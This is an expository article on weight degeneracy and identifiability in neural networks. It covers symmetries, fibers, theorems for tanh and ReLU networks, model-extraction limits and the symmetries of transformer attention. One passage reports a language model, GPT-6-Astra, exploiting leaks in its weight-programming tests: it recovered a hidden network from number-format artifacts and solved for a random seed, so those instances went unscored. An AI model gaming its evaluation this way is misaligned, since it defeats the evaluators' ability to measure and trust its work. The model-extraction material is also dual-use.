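# Weight degeneracy in trained neural networks and the recovery of their original weights

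## Weights, functions and what recovery can mean

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers that training sets. These numbers are called weights, or parameters, and include the constant terms known as biases. Weight degeneracy means that many different settings of the weights give the same function, and many more give nearly the same one. It limits what anyone can infer about a network's weights from its behavior, and what someone who has the weights can learn from them about the network.

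Most networks consist of layers. A layer takes a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a bias to each sum and passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. Each sum, together with its bias and activation function, is a neuron. A common activation function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Another is tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

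Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training examples. Gradient descent starts from random weights, computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

### A network with two neurons

Take a network with one input, two ReLU neurons and one output:

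f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x − 1) + 5·ReLU(−x + 4)

The network has six weights, three for each neuron: an incoming weight, a bias and an outgoing weight. The rising neuron, which switches on as x grows, has weights (3, −1, 2). The falling neuron, which switches off as x grows, has weights (−1, 4, 5).

Now swap the two neurons, which changes nothing because the order of a sum doesn't matter. Then double the rising neuron's incoming weight and bias and halve its outgoing weight. This changes nothing either, because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z). The result is

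g(x) = 5·ReLU(−x + 4) + 1·ReLU(6x − 2)

At x = 1, f gives 2·2 + 5·3 = 19 and g gives 5·3 + 1·4 = 19. At x = 5, f gives 2·14 + 5·0 = 28 and g gives 5·0 + 1·28 = 28. The algebra shows that f and g agree at every x, not only at these two. Yet their weights, (3, −1, 2, −1, 4, 5) for f and (−1, 4, 5, 6, −2, 1) for g, differ in every position.

A symmetry is a change of the weights that leaves the output the same on every input. Reordering the neurons of a layer along with their weights is a permutation symmetry. For ReLU neurons, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor is a rescaling symmetry. Tanh neurons do not allow rescaling, but since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights has no effect on the output. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao,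 Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the symmetries of the common building blocks, including the attention layers of language models, which have a wider range of symmetries than these neurons.

The fiber of a function is the set of all weight settings of one architecture that compute it. The fiber of f is simple enough to work out by hand. The graph of f has slope −5 up to x = 1/3, slope 1 from there to x = 4, and slope 6 beyond. A kink can occur only where a neuron switches on or off, so each of the two neurons produces one of the two kinks. A neuron with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a changes the slope by a·|w| at its kink, so that product must be 6 for the neuron at 1/3 and 5 for the neuron at 4. The slope on the far left is −5 only if the neuron at 1/3 rises and the neuron at 4 falls. Every member of the fiber therefore has a rising neuron (3k, −k, 2/k) and a falling neuron (−m, 4m,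 5/m), for some positive k and m, in either order. The fiber forms two separate two-dimensional sheets in the six-dimensional space of weights, one for each order.

Here the known symmetries account for the whole fiber, so the weights of f are identifiable, meaning that the function determines them up to those symmetries. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) uses this definition and proves that nearly every ReLU architecture has some identifiable weight settings. Other settings are not identifiable. Zhao and colleagues' survey gives the example of a single neuron ReLU(ax + b) that outputs zero everywhere. Both a = 0, b = 0 and a = 0, b = −1 give this function, and no rescaling turns one into the other.

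It is often convenient to choose one representative, called a canonical form, from each set of symmetric weight settings. For the small network, one could scale each neuron until its incoming weight is 1 or −1 and then list the neurons in increasing order of incoming weight. Both f and g then become (−1, 4, 5, 1, −1/3, 6). The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook page *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), suggests choosing a convention under which nearby weights have nearby canonical forms. Sorting can fail to do this, because a tiny change in the weights may swap two neurons with almost equal sort keys. Since the canonical form is chosen by convention, it need not be the member of the fiber that training reached.

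### Every input, or only the data at hand

Exact degeneracy, as in all the examples above, holds on every possible input. In practice, we work with a finite set of inputs, and more choices of weights can give the same outputs on that set. Suppose every x in the data lies between 5 and 10. The falling neuron is then always off, so changing its outgoing weight from 5 to 500 has no effect on the outputs for the data. The output at x = 5 is still 28, but at x = 1, outside the data, the altered network returns 1,504 instead of 19. *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) calls the set of weights that give exactly the same outputs on a particular dataset the "empirical fiber". It always contains the ordinary fiber and can be much larger.

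One can also tolerate small differences in behavior. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) argues that exact symmetry is too narrow for understanding task performance, because a change of weights can have very little effect on behavior without being exactly redundant. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of this effect called the behavioral loss, which is the average squared difference between the outputs of the changed and original networks on a set of inputs. Suppose that 99 of 100 inputs lie above 4 and one is 3.9. Raising the falling neuron's outgoing weight from 5 to 6 changes the output only at 3.9, by 0.1, so the behavioral loss is 0.01/100, or 0.0001.

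If 0.0001 is small enough to ignore, that weight lies along a degenerate direction, a direction in weight space along which the output changes little or not at all on the data considered. This is approximate degeneracy, and it depends on both the data and the tolerance. Scientists who fit equations to measurements make a similar distinction. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (2026) separates structurally non-identifiable parameters, which even noise-free measurements of the outputs cannot determine, from practically non-identifiable ones, which the available data do not determine. More varied data can resolve practical non-identifiability, but no amount of data removes a rescaling symmetry, which is structural.

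### Four aims

"Recovering the weights" can mean several things, so claims about it are easy to misread when the aim isn't stated. The examples in the table all refer to f.

| Aim | What it requires | A success for f |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact recovery | The same numbers in the same positions | (3, −1, 2, −1, 4, 5) and nothing else |
| Recovery up to symmetry | Weights that differ from the original only by known symmetries | (−1, 4, 5, 6, −2, 1) |
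| Functionally equivalent recovery | Any weights that compute the same function | f with two extra neurons, 7·ReLU(x + 1) − 7·ReLU(x + 1) |
| Imitation of behavior | Similar outputs on the inputs of interest | 6x − 2, which is right for every x from 4 upward |

The extra neurons in the third row cancel each other on every input. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) used the same method to widen a layer of a toy model from 32 to 34 neurons without changing its output. If the architecture is known and the weights are identifiable, functionally equivalent recovery and recovery up to symmetry are the same.

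*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two goals of imitation. A high-fidelity copy agrees with the original wherever possible, including on its mistakes, while a high-accuracy copy only has to give the right answers and should ideally avoid those mistakes. The paper ranks exact recovery above both but calls it "purely a strawman", because the exact weights of a ReLU network cannot be recovered from its input-output behavior.

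### Why outputs cannot pick out the original

Suppose someone can query a network any number of times and choose each input based on the earlier answers. If they run the same procedure on f and on g, the first query is the same in both runs because no answers have come back yet. Both networks return the same answer, so the next query is also the same, and so on to the end. The procedure must therefore make the same guess about the weights in both runs (or, if it uses random choices, the same guesses with the same probabilities). Since the weights of f and g differ, the guess can't be right both times. This holds for any number of queries, any amount of computing power and any precision of the answers. Outputs can at best narrow the possible weights down to a fiber, and can't show which weights in that fiber the network has.

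*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) proves a general version for a network's internal representations. Input-output behavior determines a property of the representation exactly when that property is constant across the fiber. The same logic applies to weights. For f, queries can reveal the kink positions 1/3 and 4 and the products 6 and 5, because these are the same across the whole fiber. The incoming weight of 3 and the order of the neurons vary across the fiber, so queries cannot determine them. Khilar makes the corresponding point about the last layer of a language model, which multiplies an internal vector by a matrix to get a score for each possible next piece of text. Rotating the internal vectors and undoing the rotation in the matrix leaves every score unchanged, so no statistic of the scores can distinguish the two versions.

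This is an upper limit, and actual attacks may fall well short of it. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks of width 3k that take on the order of p^k queries to extract, where p is the number of values each input feature can take (256 for an 8-bit pixel). Such a network can return zero on all but a fraction p^−k of its inputs, and an attacker has to find an input with a nonzero output by chance before recovering anything.

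Recovering more than the fiber requires side information, meaning information other than outputs, though it can be quite modest. If an outsider knew that all six weights of f were whole numbers, the infinite fiber would shrink to eight candidates, because k could only be 1 or 2, m could only be 1 or 5, and either order would still be possible.

*Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) proves that, for almost every weight setting, an observer can recover a network's exact weights and biases by seeing the activation of every neuron and knowing which neuron each belongs to. Activations on one more input than the width of the widest layer before the output are enough. The theorem requires an activation function that, like tanh, never maps two different numbers to the same value. The observer can then invert the function and solve linear equations for each neuron's weights and bias. The theorem does not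 apply to ReLU, which maps all negative numbers to zero.

In practice, side information more often means knowledge of the training process, access to related models or a reference copy of the original. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) reports accidental cases of the first two, from tests of how well the language model GPT-6-Astra could work on the weight files of small networks. One task supplied a damaged network B and proposed repairs of the form B + s(H − B), where H was the hidden healthy network and s an undisclosed strength. The entries of H were single-precision numbers, which lie on a coarser grid than the number format used for the repairs. GPT-6-Astra tried different values of s, calculated the H that each one implied, and looked for the value that put the entries on the coarser grid. In one case it recovered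 H exactly with s = 0.925, where the average distance from the grid was 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ grid steps, compared with about a quarter of a step at unrelated values.

The model used this leak in 61 of 110 instances, and the researchers did not score those instances. Elsewhere it found weights that training had never changed, which still held the raw output of the random number generator used to set the starting weights. In one instance, 833 of these weights were enough to solve for the generator's internal state and then its seed. Both methods recovered something hidden exactly, without using a network's outputs.

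### What depends on the answer

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithm inside a network from its weights and activations. Bushnaq and colleagues regard degeneracy as a central obstacle to it, because a network's weights mix what the computation depends on with what is arbitrary. Rescaling is the simplest case. In f, the outgoing weight is 5 for the falling neuron and 2 for the rising neuron. Setting k to 0.1 changes the rising neuron to (0.3, −0.1, 20), which gives it the larger outgoing weight without changing the function. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) note in *The Loss Kernel* that this undermines interpretability methods that rely on the absolute size of individual weights.

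In *Symmetries of Neural Networks*, Shalizi doubts that we should read meaning into single neurons. One neuron may respond to a particular face, but if equivalent networks exist in which no single neuron does, finding it was luck. This doubt applies only if neurons can be blended into one another without changing the network's function, as they can in purely linear networks. The small example doesn't allow such blending, since in every member of f's fiber one neuron makes the kink at 1/3 and the other makes the kink at 4. How much the doubt undermines interpretation therefore depends on what a given network's fiber contains, and on how much larger the set of equivalent networks becomes when small changes in output are allowed.

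The limit on exact recovery does little to protect a model's owner from theft. Jagielski and colleagues write that attackers may extract a model to save the cost of building one, or to prepare further attacks, for example by searching the copy for inputs that fool the original. A functionally equivalent copy serves both purposes as well as the original weights would.

In a dispute over ownership, the weights themselves are evidence. A thief who has the weight file can reorder and rescale the neurons, as with f and g, until no entry matches, while the model still works as before. Converting both networks to a canonical form removes these differences. Comparison is harder when the networks differ by more than the known symmetries. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard in general, even with both sets of weights, so an efficient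 method for all cases is unlikely to exist. A number-for-number match is strong evidence of copying. Queries could not have singled out those numbers, so whoever holds the matching file very probably had access to the original file or to some trace of it.

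## Theorems on feedforward networks

For the two-neuron network f, two kinks determined the weights up to reordering and rescaling. Around 1990 Robert Hecht-Nielsen began to ask whether larger networks that compute the same function must also have the same weights, up to the obvious symmetries. In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, Fefferman and Markel credit him with posing this uniqueness problem. Most of the answers concern feedforward networks, in which signals pass from the input through one or more hidden layers to the output and never loop back. The theorems usually assume exact knowledge of the function on every possible input, which nobody has in practice, so they describe the most that anyone could learn about the weights from the outputs.

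### One hidden layer of tanh neurons

A network with one input and n hidden tanh neurons computes

d + a₁·tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₙ·tanh(bₙx + cₙ)

Héctor Sussmann solved the uniqueness problem for this architecture in 1992. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates the result. A weight setting is reducible if at least one of these conditions holds:

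- some outgoing weight aᵢ is zero, so the neuron is disconnected from the output
- some incoming weight bᵢ is zero, so the neuron's output is constant
- two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias, (bᵢ, cᵢ) = (bⱼ, cⱼ)
- two neurons have opposite ones, (bᵢ, cᵢ) = −(bⱼ, cⱼ)

Sussmann proved that these are exactly the cases in which fewer neurons could compute the same function. In all other cases the weights are irreducible, and two irreducible sets of weights compute the same function only if they differ by reordering neurons and flipping their signs.

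Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, set out a proof idea that uses complex numbers. On the real line tanh stays between −1 and 1, but it grows without bound near the complex numbers ±iπ/2, ±3iπ/2 and so on, which are called its poles. The function's values on the real line determine its values at complex inputs, and therefore where its poles are.

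The poles of a neuron a·tanh(bx + c) in the complex plane determine its weights up to a sign flip. They lie on the vertical line through −c/b, the first one above the real axis is at height π/(2|b|), and the residue at each is a/b. For 3·tanh(2x − 4), the line passes through 2, the height is π/4, and the residue is 1.5. This gives |b| = 2, c = −2b and a = 1.5b. The weights (a, b, c) are therefore (3, 2, −4) or (−3, −2, 4), which are the same neuron with its signs flipped.

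If several neurons have poles on the same line, the pole nearest the real axis comes from the neuron with the largest |b|. It can't come from two neurons, because they would have the same or opposite (b, c), and the setting would be reducible. So we can recover that neuron's parameters, subtract its contribution from the function, and move on to the next neuron.

The neurons can be ordered in n! ways and their signs chosen in 2ⁿ ways, and in an irreducible network no two of these combinations give the same list of weights. The fiber therefore contains exactly n!·2ⁿ weight settings: 8 for two neurons, about 3.7 billion for ten and about 10²⁵⁴ for 128. These settings are isolated points, so no small change to the weights of an irreducible tanh network leaves its function the same.

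Other mathematicians soon extended the result to more activation functions. *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (Albertini and Sontag, 1993) proves a counterpart for continuous-time networks with feedback.

### Networks with neurons to spare

Reducible networks have much larger fibers. Suppose a network has two tanh neurons but its function is 3·tanh(x), which needs only one. Writing each neuron as (outgoing weight, incoming weight, bias), the possibilities include:

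- (a, 1, 0) and (3 − a, 1, 0) for any a, so that two duplicates share the work
- (3, 1, 0) and (0, b, c) for any b and c, so that the second neuron is disconnected
- (3, 1, 0) and (a, 0, c) for any a and c, with an output bias that cancels the second neuron's constant output

The first family is a line in weight space, the second is a plane and the third is a curved surface. The families also connect to each other. For example, a neuron (3, 1, 0) and an idle neuron (0, 0, 0) can swap parameters without the function changing at any point. First, the idle neuron's incoming weight rises to 1, which has no effect while its outgoing weight is zero. Then the outgoing weight of 3 shifts gradually from the first neuron to the second, and finally the first neuron's incoming weight falls to 0.

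Farrugia-Roberts proves that the fiber of any reducible setting in this architecture is connected by paths made of straight segments. If the function needs at most half of the available neurons, seven segments are enough to connect any two settings in the fiber.

Redundant neurons also complicate the choice of a canonical form. Rüger and Ossen's earlier algorithm flips the signs of each neuron with a negative bias and then sorts the neurons by bias, but two reducible networks that compute the same function can still get different canonical forms. Farrugia-Roberts's algorithm first merges duplicate neurons, absorbs constant neurons into the output bias and sets the weights of redundant neurons to zero, then fixes the signs and sorts. Two weight settings then have the same canonical form exactly when they compute the same function.

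Reducible settings have zero volume in weight space, so random weights are almost never reducible. Farrugia-Roberts argues that reducible settings may still matter, because training does not pick weights at random and may favor solutions that use fewer neurons. A network that is only nearly reducible also has some freedom in its weights. For example, if two neurons are nearly identical, shifting outgoing weight from one to the other hardly changes the output.

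### Deeper tanh networks

With more hidden layers, the poles cluster. Near a pole of a first-layer neuron, the input to a second-layer neuron grows without limit and takes infinitely many of the values at which tanh has a pole. The second-layer neuron therefore has infinitely many poles clustered around that point. The poles of a third-layer neuron cluster around each of those, and the pattern continues in deeper layers.

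Fefferman and Markel use this pattern to determine the architecture. They start with all the singularities of the output function, keep only the points that others cluster around, and repeat until none are left. The number of rounds is the number of layers. The last nonempty set contains evenly spaced rows of points, one for each first-layer neuron, and the position and spacing of a row give that neuron's weights and bias up to sign. They then recover the later layers one at a time.

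Charles Fefferman published the full proof in 1994, in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*. The proof requires all weights and biases to be nonzero and the biases within a layer to differ in absolute value. It also requires that the ratio of the weights from one neuron to any two neurons in the next layer not be a fraction with a small denominator (up to 100 times the square of the next layer's width). This condition is needed because rows of poles can merge. For example, a row at the even numbers and a row at the odd numbers together look the same as a single row at all the whole numbers.

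These conditions exclude any network with a missing connection, and Fefferman asked for weaker ones. Vlačić and Bölcskei supplied them 26 years later for tanh networks with any feedforward wiring. Their theorem requires only that every neuron leads to the output and that no two neurons with the same inputs have the same or exactly opposite incoming weights and biases. The network's function then determines its wiring, weights and biases up to reordering and sign flips.

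Their method relates the freedom in the weights to identities of the activation function, and some activation functions have many more identities than tanh. The clipped ReLU c(t), which is 0 for t below 0, t from 0 to 1, and 1 for t above 1, satisfies c(t) = ½c(2t) + ½c(2t − 1). One neuron can therefore be split into two, and those can be split again indefinitely, without changing the network's function. Ordinary ReLU falls outside the theory for a different reason: some of its redundancies appear only across layers. For example, ReLU(−ReLU(x)) is zero for every x.

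### How folds reveal ReLU neurons

The function of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined along folds, the higher-dimensional version of the kinks in f. Take a network with two inputs, x and y, two first-layer neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(y), and one second-layer neuron

ReLU(2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1)

The first-layer neurons switch on along the lines x = 0 and y = 0. The second-layer neuron switches on where 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) = 1. This is the horizontal line y = 1 for negative x, the sloping line 2x + y = 1 when x and y are both positive, and the vertical line x = ½ for negative y. The second-layer neuron's fold therefore bends each time it crosses a first-layer fold.

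When a fold bends where it crosses another, the fold that bends belongs to the later layer. The size of the bend gives the weight connecting the two neurons. At x = 0, the direction perpendicular to the fold changes from (0, 1) to (2, 1), and the difference of 2 in the first coordinate is the weight from the first neuron.

David Rolnick and Konrad Kording built a reconstruction method on this in 2020. As Grillo and Montúfar explain, it works if every fold of one layer crosses every fold of the next and all the folds remain visible in the output. Even then, it may leave open which side of its fold a neuron in the last hidden layer is active on. Since ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z, reversing a neuron changes the function only by a linear term, and the linear terms of several reversed neurons can cancel. For example, for every x,

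ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) + 1

Such a cancellation requires an exact coincidence among the weights, so it doesn't happen for generic weights, meaning all weight settings except a negligible set.

For certain architectures, two groups found whole regions of weight space where the network's function determines its weights, up to symmetry, within a restricted class of weight settings. Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert (2020) used their own argument to cover networks whose layers never get wider from the input onward. Elisenda Grigsby, Kathryn Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) showed that the conditions for Rolnick and Kording's method hold in such regions when every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. Neither theorem covers a network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 1,000 and 128 neurons, and 10 outputs (784-1000-128-10 for short).

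Grillo and Montúfar removed these restrictions in May 2026 by proving that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has an open set of identifiable weights. "Open" means that all settings close enough to one in the set also belong to it, so the identifiable weights fill a region with positive volume.

The proof builds a suitable network one layer at a time. Within a chosen region of input space, the folds of each layer are almost parallel and never meet, while every fold of the next layer crosses all of them. At least one neuron in each layer is active on every input in the region, which keeps the earlier folds visible. These properties survive small changes to the weights, so the construction gives an open set of weights.

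The folds only distinguish these weights from other generic weights, so a special, non-generic setting might still compute the same function. But the special settings have fewer dimensions, as do the functions they compute, so they can't compute every function in the open set. Removing the functions they do compute still leaves an open set, and its members are identifiable among all possible weights. Phuong and Lampert's theorem had shown identifiability only among generic weights.

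### How many weight directions change the function

The theorem also gives the functional dimension of these architectures, which is roughly the number of independent ways small changes to the weights can change the function. For given weights and a finite set of inputs, the list of the network's outputs on those inputs can move in some number of independent directions as the weights change slightly. The functional dimension is the largest such number over all choices of weights and inputs.

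Grillo and Montúfar prove that this dimension equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron removes one dimension because it can be rescaled continuously without changing the function. Reordering neurons doesn't reduce the dimension because it jumps between separate weight settings. The theorem doesn't cover the network f, which has only one input, but f fits the same pattern. It has six weights and two hidden neurons, and four numbers describe its function (two kink positions and two changes of slope).

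Now take the architecture 784-128-128-10, a natural size for sorting images of 28 by 28 pixels into ten classes.

| Connection | Weights between neurons | Biases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input to first hidden layer | 784 × 128 = 100,352 | 128 |
| First to second hidden layer | 128 × 128 = 16,384 | 128 |
| Second hidden layer to output | 128 × 10 = 1,280 | 10 |
| Total | 118,016 | 266 |

That makes 118,282 parameters. Subtracting one for each of the 256 hidden neurons gives a functional dimension of 118,026. At the best weight settings, rescaling accounts for about 0.2 percent of the directions, and every other direction changes the function on some input. If trained networks of this kind are highly degenerate, the standard symmetries can't be the main reason.

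### Where identifiability fails

An open set can still be a small part of weight space, and the non-identifiable weights also contain open sets. A neuron in the second hidden layer receives the outputs of ReLU neurons, which are never negative. If its bias and all its incoming weights are negative, it always outputs zero, and its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the network's output. The weights and bias stay negative under small enough changes, so such networks form an open set.

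For tanh networks with one hidden layer, non-identifiability always means that some neuron could be removed. Grillo and Montúfar prove that this is false for ReLU. Their counterexample uses two neurons in the last hidden layer that are active on every input. Such neurons only pass on weighted sums, so part of one sum can be added to the other. If p and q are their outputs, and they enter the network's outputs as αp + βq, we can replace p with p + q/10 and β with β − α/10 without changing the network's outputs. Yet neither neuron is removable, since together they carry two independent sums and one neuron can carry only one. Open sets of such networks exist whenever there are at least two hidden layers, all widths are at least two, and the last hidden layer has at least four neurons. Shalizi's doubt about reading meaning into single neurons applies fully to at least the always-active neurons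 in these networks.

Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, work out the complete generic fiber for networks with two hidden layers, the first no wider than the input. (The output is the third layer.) For generic weights, such a network is non-identifiable exactly when the second hidden layer has one of three sign patterns:

- a neuron whose incoming weights and bias are all negative
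- a neuron whose incoming weights and bias are all positive
- positive weights from one particular first-layer neuron to every second-layer neuron, with all the other incoming weights and all the biases negative

The first pattern gives a neuron that is never active, and the second gives one that is always active. Even a single always-active neuron has some freedom, because adjusting the output biases can offset any small change in its bias. With k always-active neurons, blending and bias shifts together add k² dimensions to the fiber beyond ordinary rescaling, provided k is smaller than both the width of the first hidden layer and the number of outputs.

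The third pattern produces what the paper calls a hidden hyperplane, a first-layer fold that leaves no trace in the output. Take the second-layer neuron

ReLU(2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) − 4)

The second-layer neuron can be active only when x > 2, so its output doesn't show that the first neuron switches on at x = 0. Changing the first neuron to ReLU(x + 1) and the second-layer bias from −4 to −6 leaves the function the same. The first neuron could switch on at any x ≤ 2. This freedom involves only biases, and no rescaling or reordering can produce it. If the second hidden layer has just one neuron, some first-layer neurons can also reverse direction.

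Since the test uses only signs, counting sign patterns gives the share of weight settings that are non-identifiable. With two inputs and two neurons in each hidden layer, 17 of every 32 settings (about 53 percent) are identifiable. The identifiable share rises very quickly with width. In the 784-128-128-10 network, each second-layer neuron has 128 incoming weights and a bias, and the chance that all 129 have the same sign is 2⁻¹²⁸. There are 128 such neurons, so at most about 2⁻¹²¹ of weight space is non-identifiable (the third pattern is far rarer).

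This nearly settles whether random weights are identifiable in that architecture. It is less informative about trained weights, since training could push all of a neuron's incoming weights toward the same sign. For deeper networks, or a first hidden layer wider than the input, the share of identifiable weights is still unknown. Checking each pair of neighboring layers separately is not enough to show that a deeper network is identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct a network in which the first two layers are identifiable together, as are the second and third, but all three together are not.

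For generic weights in these two-hidden-layer architectures, the complete description of the fiber also gives a polynomial-time test of whether two networks compute the same function. This problem is NP-hard in general.

For some exceptional weights, a network's outputs don't determine which layer produces which fold in the function's graph. Grillo and Montúfar give the example min{0, max{y − x + 1, −y}}, whose graph has three folds that meet at a point. They write down three ReLU networks that compute this function, and in each one a different fold comes from the first layer. They also conjecture that some architectures containing a single-neuron layer have no identifiable weights at all.

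### Finitely many inputs and small errors

Anyone who queries a network sees only finitely many outputs, so *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (Pierre Stock and Rémi Gribonval, 2021) defines identifiability relative to a chosen set of inputs. It describes a ReLU network by the products of the weights and biases along paths through it, which rescaling doesn't change. When the set of active neurons on each input is fixed, the outputs are linear in these products. In f, the two paths from input to output have the products 3·2 = 6 and −1·5 = −5, and the two paths that start at a bias have −1·2 = −2 and 4·5 = 20. Where both neurons are active, the output is therefore (6 − 5)x + (−2 + 20), or x + 18.

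Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2021), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, give conditions under which a network's function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling. The conditions apply to ReLU networks that narrow toward the output, including some that Phuong and Lampert's theorem leaves out. Later work by Bona-Pellissier and colleagues studies local identifiability, a weaker property that is easier to establish from a finite set of inputs. It requires that no nearby weights, apart from rescaled copies, give the same outputs, but distant weights still might.

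For f, the outputs at −1, 0, 5 and 6 are enough for local identifiability. The first two determine the line on the left, which comes from the falling neuron alone, and the last two determine the line on the right, which comes from the rising neuron alone. The 784-128-128-10 network returns ten numbers per input, so determining its 118,026 dimensions takes at least 11,803 inputs. No number of inputs is enough if some neuron is inactive on all of them.

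Measurement error makes recovery harder, even when every weight is identifiable. Ideally, networks that compute similar functions would have similar weights, a property called inverse stability. Dennis Elbrächter, Julius Berner and Philipp Grohs studied this property for ReLU networks in 2019, and it can fail badly. One cause is a steep but very small rise in the function. For example, 100·ReLU(x) − 100·ReLU(x − 0.0001) climbs from 0 to 0.01 and then stays flat, so it is never more than 0.01 away from the zero function. But its slope changes by 100 at each kink. In any two-neuron network that computes it, each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights must therefore multiply to 100 in absolute value, so at least one of them has an absolute value of 10 or more. A network with all its weights at zero computes almost the same function with very different weights.

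Large weights aren't necessary for the failure. Compare these two functions, which are small changes to the two sides of the earlier identity:

1.01·ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU(−x) + 1.01·ReLU(x − 1) + 1

The two functions never differ by more than 0.01, and each has identifiable weights in the architecture with two hidden neurons and an output bias. The neuron that switches at 0 is active to the right of 0 in the first network and to the left in the second. The output biases are 0 and 1, and reordering or rescaling the neurons does not bring them closer. Replacing 1.01 with 1.000001 shrinks the difference between the functions to a millionth, while the output biases still differ by 1. An attacker whose measurements are slightly less precise than that could fit either network to the same data and could not tell which was the original.

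## Symmetries of transformers

Language models are transformers, which alternate feed-forward layers with attention layers. In a feed-forward network, an activation function separates each weight matrix from the next, and for most networks the only weight changes that preserve the output are reordering neurons and rescaling them or flipping their signs. Inside attention, some weight matrices multiply each other directly, so whole blocks of weights can be mixed without changing the output.

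### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector. The number of entries in each vector is the model width, for example 4,096. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's vector. The vectors that accumulate these updates are called the residual stream. After the last layer, an output matrix turns a token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

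Attention layers move information between tokens. Each attention layer consists of heads, and each head has four weight matrices: Q, K, V and O. A head takes the row vector xₘ at position m and computes a query xₘQ, a key xₘK and a value xₘV, each with 128 entries (the head width). The score between positions m and n is the dot product of the query at m and the key at n. The softmax function turns the scores for position m into positive weights aₘₙ that add up to 1. The head averages the values with these weights and multiplies the average by O to get an update with 4,096 entries.

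Feed-forward layers process each token separately. In many current models these layers are gated, meaning that each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the input, applies an activation function to one, and multiplies the result by the other.

Before each layer, a step called RMSNorm divides the token's vector by the root mean square of its entries. It then multiplies each entry by a learned number, the gain.

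### What a head leaves open

Apart from a fixed scaling constant, a head's scores and outputs are

score = (xₘQ)(xₙK)ᵀ = xₘ(QKᵀ)xₙᵀ

output = Σₙ aₘₙ(xₙV)O = Σₙ aₘₙxₙ(VO)

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The four matrices enter only through the products QKᵀ and VO. For any invertible 128 × 128 matrix S, we can replace Q with QS and K with K(S⁻¹)ᵀ, because QS·S⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ. In the same way, any invertible T lets us replace V with VT and O with T⁻¹O.

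For example, suppose the head width is 2, a query is (1, 2) and a key is (3, 4), so the score is 3 + 8 = 11. Adding the query's first entry to its second gives (1, 3). Subtracting the key's second entry from its first gives (−1, 4). The score is now −1 + 12, which is still 11. The same two changes preserve the score of every other query-key pair.

S and T have 128² = 16,384 entries each, so a head has 32,768 free dimensions out of 4 × 4,096 × 128 = 2,097,152 weights, or 1.6 percent. Each entry counts as a free dimension because different choices of S and T give different weights, except at special settings, as Wang and Wang (2026) show in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*. In *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, Morrow (2026) derives a general formula for the free share of the attention weights, which is 1/(2H) when H heads divide the model width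 equally. This gives 1/2 for a single head and 1/64 for the 32 heads here.

The freedom in Q and K doesn't make either of them superfluous. *Your Query Is My Key* (SS, 2026) considers using the same matrix for both. This would make the score matrix symmetric, so the score between any two tokens would be the same in both directions, and a token's score with itself could never be negative. Sharing the matrix would also remove 524,288 weights per head, although only 16,384 dimensions of Q and K are redundant.

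Reordering the attention heads in a layer also leaves its output unchanged, because the layer sums the heads' outputs. With 32 heads there are 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, possible orders.

Some models add biases to the queries, keys and values. Morrow shows that the key and value biases are redundant in ordinary attention. A key bias adds the same amount to every score for a given query, which doesn't change the softmax output. A value bias passes through the average unchanged because the attention weights add up to 1, so the layer's output bias can absorb it.

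### Rotary encoding and shared keys

The scores so far don't depend on where tokens are in the text. Many models add this information with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which splits the 128 entries of each query and key into 64 pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It rotates each point by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different rate for each pair. The score becomes xₘQRKᵀxₙᵀ, where the rotation R depends only on m − n.

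R now sits between S and S⁻¹, so they cancel only if S commutes with R (SR = RS) for every distance. The change in the small example does not commute with every R. If the distance adds a quarter turn to the key, (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3) and the original score is −4 + 6 = 2. The altered key (−1, 4) becomes (−4, −1), and its score with the altered query (1, 3) is −7.

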